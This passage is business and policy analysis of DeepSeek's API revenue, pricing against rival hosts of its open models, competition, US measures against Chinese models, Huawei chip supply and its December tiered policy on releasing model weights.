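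OpenRouter's ranking leaves out direct customers, which matters most for the American companies. Anthropic's filing lists about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. Any seven of them would have been worth about as much as all of DeepSeek's sales from January to July. Companies of that size usually have reasons to buy from the maker or a large cloud provider, and the ranking doesn't count that use.

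### Other companies that run DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek also competes with other hosts of its own open models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, doubted that Chinese developers could turn the popularity of open models into a lasting business. DeepSeek has since shown that it can earn something from them, but its high API margin makes it easy for rivals to undercut its prices.

If DeepSeek spends 17 cents on serving customers for every dollar of API sales, a host with the same serving costs could charge half as much and still have a gross margin of 66%. The host would also have no training to pay for. If DeepSeek had to match that price and its volume stayed the same, a $1 billion run rate would fall to $500 million, and its gross profit on the API would fall from $829 million to $329 million.

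DeepSeek's discount for cached input has protected it so far. The table compares DeepSeek's current prices for V4.1 Flash with the cheapest V4 Flash offer on OpenRouter in June, for 100 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. It assumes that the host behind the June offer still charges the same prices and gives no discount for cached input.

| Cached share of input | DeepSeek, off-peak | DeepSeek, peak | June host |
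|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15.60 | $31.20 | $9.18 |
| 50% | $8.25 | $16.50 | $9.18 |
| 80% | $3.84 | $7.68 | $9.18 |
| 97% | $1.34 | $2.68 | $9.18 |

DeepSeek is much cheaper for coding agents. The host is cheaper when less than 44% of the input repeats, or less than 75% during DeepSeek's peak hours. A company that sorts a million different customer emails repeats little beyond its instructions, so it has good reason to use the host instead if the older model is good enough. Such customers also pay DeepSeek the most per token.

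OpenRouter's figures suggest that some customers have already left DeepSeek. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* reports that four DeepSeek models handled 69.6 trillion tokens in the week to 1 November, including 6.6 trillion handled by two versions of V4 Flash. DeepSeek had stopped running V4 Flash in September, so other companies must have served the V4 Flash tokens, unless OpenRouter counted redirected requests under the old names.

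Outside hosts may have served a larger share. The September version of V4.1 Flash still handled 14.9 trillion tokens that week, although DeepSeek had released an updated version through the same access point two weeks earlier. If DeepSeek had also stopped running the September version, outside hosts served at least 31% of the tokens that OpenRouter credited to DeepSeek's models.

Together AI, Fireworks AI and Doubleword have all sold access to DeepSeek models. V4.1 Flash's size makes it less suitable for small hosts than V4 Flash was. But the Huawei software that DeepSeek published in December includes the code for managing memory and scheduling requests, which a competitor would otherwise have had to write itself. A Chinese cloud company with enough Huawei cards could now come much closer to DeepSeek's costs.

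### Cheap models from rivals

Tencent launched a small model called Hy4 flash on 16 November. In its second week it handled 26.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, second only to DeepSeek. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash was fourth, behind the older version of V4.1 Flash, and models from MiniMax and Moonshot were also in the top ten.

More models arrived in the first days of December. 钛媒体's weekly digest lists Step 5 from the Chinese developer StepFun, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and a preview from China Telecom that came with a billion free tokens. MiniMax released M4, an open model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 4 December.

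M4 competes with V4 Pro rather than with the Flash models. MiniMax charges 0.3 yuan per million tokens of cached input, 5 yuan for new input and 20 yuan for output:

97 × 0.3 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 20 = 64.10 yuan

The sample workload therefore costs about seven times as much on M4 as on V4.1 Flash off-peak. M4 also costs more than V4 Pro off-peak, but it is 23% cheaper during Chinese office hours, which gives V4 Pro's daytime customers another reason to leave.

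Developers on OpenRouter can switch models very quickly. MiniMax offered M3.1 Flash free until late October. Its weekly traffic fell from a peak of 13.7 trillion tokens in the last free week to 6.2 trillion in the first paid week and 3.4 trillion by mid-November, a drop of three quarters within three weeks. Some of those users presumably wanted only free tokens and would never have paid for any model, but no technical barrier kept users from leaving.

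The whole ranking on OpenRouter changed within a year. In the first week of December 2025, the platform handled 6.18 trillion tokens, and the top models all came from xAI, Anthropic and Google. A year later it handled about 40 times as many tokens, two fifths of them through a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's position is too recent to be considered secure.

DeepSeek has held up well against the newcomers so far. Its four leading models had 36% of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of November and 38% in the middle of the month. By the end of the month, the October version of V4.1 Flash had 40% on its own. Part of that version's rise came from customers switching from the older one, but DoNews calculates that the two together grew by 22% in the last week of October. Hy4 flash's tokens apparently came from other models or from new demand, because DeepSeek's traffic jumped in the same week.

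DeepSeek is also trying to give customers a reason to stay other than price. It set up a product department in October, and its agent software, Harness, had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 plug-ins from outside developers by 4 November, according to *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026). If the 92 trillion daily tokens and the user count refer to about the same time, each user used an average of about 60 million tokens a day, worth about 79 cents at off-peak prices and the sample mix.

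A developer who has built a set of plug-ins for Harness will hesitate to switch to a rival. But Harness also has a layer that accepts plug-ins written for Anthropic's Claude Code. This makes it easier to move to DeepSeek, but it also means that some users have plug-ins that work elsewhere. 李 doubts that any company can stay ahead for long, since the main feature of one company's launch is often standard across the industry a few months later.

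DeepSeek also faces competition from larger rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes an estimate from Anthropic's filing that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic gave up more than eight times DeepSeek's seven-month revenue in a single quarter, and its sales still grew by 47%. It could afford to cut prices much further on its smaller models to win DeepSeek's customers, but it probably has little interest in them at present, because it is short of computing capacity and earns far more per token from its existing customers.

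### American measures against Chinese models

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

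The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in June. Its paper *Red Lines* (2026) says at least seven Chinese developers have open models that are formidable at coding and agent tasks, and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to national security.

The security case combines several risks that call for different remedies. A company that uses DeepSeek's API sends its code and documents to a Chinese firm. A company that runs the weights on its own machines avoids this, but it still relies on a model whose training it can't inspect, and a hidden flaw in the code the model writes could end up in a power station or a bank. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that anyone with enough computing power can also use open weights for cyberattacks. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would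 help with the first two risks but not the third, because it wouldn't apply to attackers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for open models at a closed House hearing on 1 December. He said they let researchers test and improve AI safety, and let start-ups build businesses without depending on a few large companies. He wanted Americans to be free to use both open and closed models, subject to strict evaluation, suitable safeguards and national security law. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. Much of it would also apply to American open models, which the chairmen want more of. They and Huang disagree less about openness than about whether American companies should build on Chinese models until American ones are as good and as cheap.

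None of this would cost DeepSeek much revenue soon. American companies that run the weights themselves or buy from American hosts don't pay DeepSeek, so it would lose no sales if they stopped, and it has few direct customers in the United States. On Ramp's index, only about one in a thousand American businesses was paying DeepSeek before interest picked up again in the summer.

A rule that covered OpenRouter would do more damage. If the platform had to drop Chinese models, DeepSeek would lose at most the revenue from its tokens there. At the late-November volume, the October version of V4.1 Flash would bring in $69 million a year with the sample workload's mix, or about $200 million with 80% of input cached. That is 7% to 20% of a $1 billion run rate. The true loss would be smaller, because other hosts already serve some of those tokens and some developers would open an account with DeepSeek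 instead.

US policymakers are also discussing a disclosure rule. If it required companies to tell their customers which Chinese models they use, it would be formally milder than a ban but could affect many more companies. A software firm that is comfortable using DeepSeek might still be very reluctant to explain that choice to a hospital or a defence supplier. Such a rule would again hurt the American hosts first, and would hurt DeepSeek mainly through its reputation.

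American measures could hurt DeepSeek more if allied countries copied them, and they already limit how far it can grow. Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers that each bring in over $1 million a year, and DeepSeek is unlikely to win the American ones, however good its next model is.

### Chips

DeepSeek needs chips both to serve customers and to train new models, and Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's much more easily for serving than for training. On V4.1 Flash, about 2.7 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT cards do the work of one of the Nvidia chips in DeepSeek's comparison.

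The number of cards that DeepSeek needs for its current sales is small. Huawei can at first supply about 16,000 cards for the planned data centre in Inner Mongolia. At off-peak prices and an average load of 40%, each would bring in about 59 yuan an hour:

16,000 × 59 × 24 × 365 = 8.3 billion yuan

That is about $1.2 billion a year, more than the total run rate Liang reported in September. DeepSeek could therefore keep serving its current customers on Huawei cards even if American export controls cut off every new Nvidia chip, provided Huawei delivered the cards.

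DeepSeek will have to compete for those cards. Zhipu launched GLM 5.3 Flash in August with the support of 100,000 Chinese-made cards, according to Wallstreetcn, and MiniMax has adapted M4 to chips from Huawei and Alibaba. DeepSeek has published its Huawei software, which makes the cards more useful to everyone and so probably harder to buy. M4's design offers another way around the shortage. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said it needs less of the fast, expensive memory that AI chips carry and relies more on ordinary solid-state disks.

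Training is the harder problem. China Telecom trained its new preview model entirely on Chinese chips, and at 285 billion parameters it is almost exactly the size of V4 Flash. Chinese chips can therefore train a model as large as the one behind much of DeepSeek's revenue. But this is little evidence that they can train the 2-trillion and 8-trillion-parameter models DeepSeek wants next, which need far more computation.

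Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite leading Chinese AI founders who say a shortage of computing power has put China about two years behind the United States. American rivals are also buying far more computing power. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing, and its listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two funding rounds in 2026.

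Anthropic's accounts show that money can't fully solve a shortage of computing power. In the third quarter it rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, which it named as a main cause of its operating loss. DeepSeek has fewer sellers to choose from, and American lawmakers are watching where Nvidia's chips go. At the December hearing they asked Huang why Singapore had once accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue. He answered that customers were billed there but used the chips elsewhere, many of them in the United States.

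If chips ran short, DeepSeek would probably protect training first, given Liang's priorities. Customers would then face slower answers or another price rise. The greater danger to revenue would come a year or so later if DeepSeek couldn't train a better model. It would then be selling an old model that dozens of other companies could also run, while Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax sold new ones.

### The December risk policy

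On 3 December, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on the most serious risks from its models. The company remains committed to open weights, but it will no longer release every model's weights automatically. *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (TechNode, 2026) and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describe the conditions for release.

DeepSeek will test each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. In each area it compares the model with others that already exist and assigns one of three levels:

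- L1 means that the model is less capable than the best open model. DeepSeek can release the weights once the model passes the normal safety assessment.
- L2 means that it matches or beats the best open model but falls short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek must then analyse the risks further, apply safeguards and get approval for the release.
- L3 means that it matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

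An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek assesses the API separately from the weights because it can filter requests and cut off customers on its own servers. A downloaded model doesn't have those protections, so DeepSeek tests models without them before publishing the weights.

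When MiniMax or Moonshot publishes a stronger open model, the threshold for L2 rises, and DeepSeek can release a model that would have needed the committee's approval a month before. V4.1 Flash would probably count as L1 in most areas today, since K3.1 Pro ranks above it on general ability. General rankings are an imperfect guide to specific areas, though, such as knowledge of biology. The committee will matter most for DeepSeek's larger models, and only when DeepSeek is ahead of every other open developer.

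Those are also the models that DeepSeek could sell at the highest price. If the committee held back a new model's weights but allowed it on the API, no other host could compete with DeepSeek to serve it. Outside hosts served an estimated 31% of the tokens from DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter. If all those hosts' customers had to buy from DeepSeek instead, its own volume there would rise by about 45% (100 / 69 ≈ 1.45). DeepSeek could also keep its price up for as long as the weights stayed private. Delaying the weights by only a few months would cover much of the period in which a new model earns the most.

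DeepSeek is unlikely to gain the full 45%. Some customers use outside hosts because they don't want to send data to China, and they would switch to another open model. Others chose DeepSeek because they could take the weights and leave if it raised prices or shut a model down. That option proved useful in September, when DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and other hosts kept it running. DeepSeek would also lose the free publicity and outside improvements that an open release brings, and rivals such as Zhipu and MiniMax would gladly take over as the most open developer.

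Withholding its best weights would probably raise DeepSeek's revenue for a year or so, but after that it could weaken the reputation that brings developers in. The committee therefore has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to refuse a release, though a team that has spent a year on a model will want the world to use it. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety and business conflict. Here, both may often favor withholding the model, which makes the promise easier to keep but also makes it hard for outsiders to tell why DeepSeek withheld it.

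The Chinese government may make part of the decision for DeepSeek. In August, Cheung and Wang described an emerging official approach that also has three levels. Developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. DeepSeek's policy is so similar that the company may have written it partly with future rules in mind.

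A security review would delay DeepSeek somewhat. Confining a model to China would hurt sales much more than anything the House chairmen have proposed, because DeepSeek would lose that model's foreign API customers as well as the downloads. But Beijing has reason to use that power sparingly, since open models help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a common target to design for.
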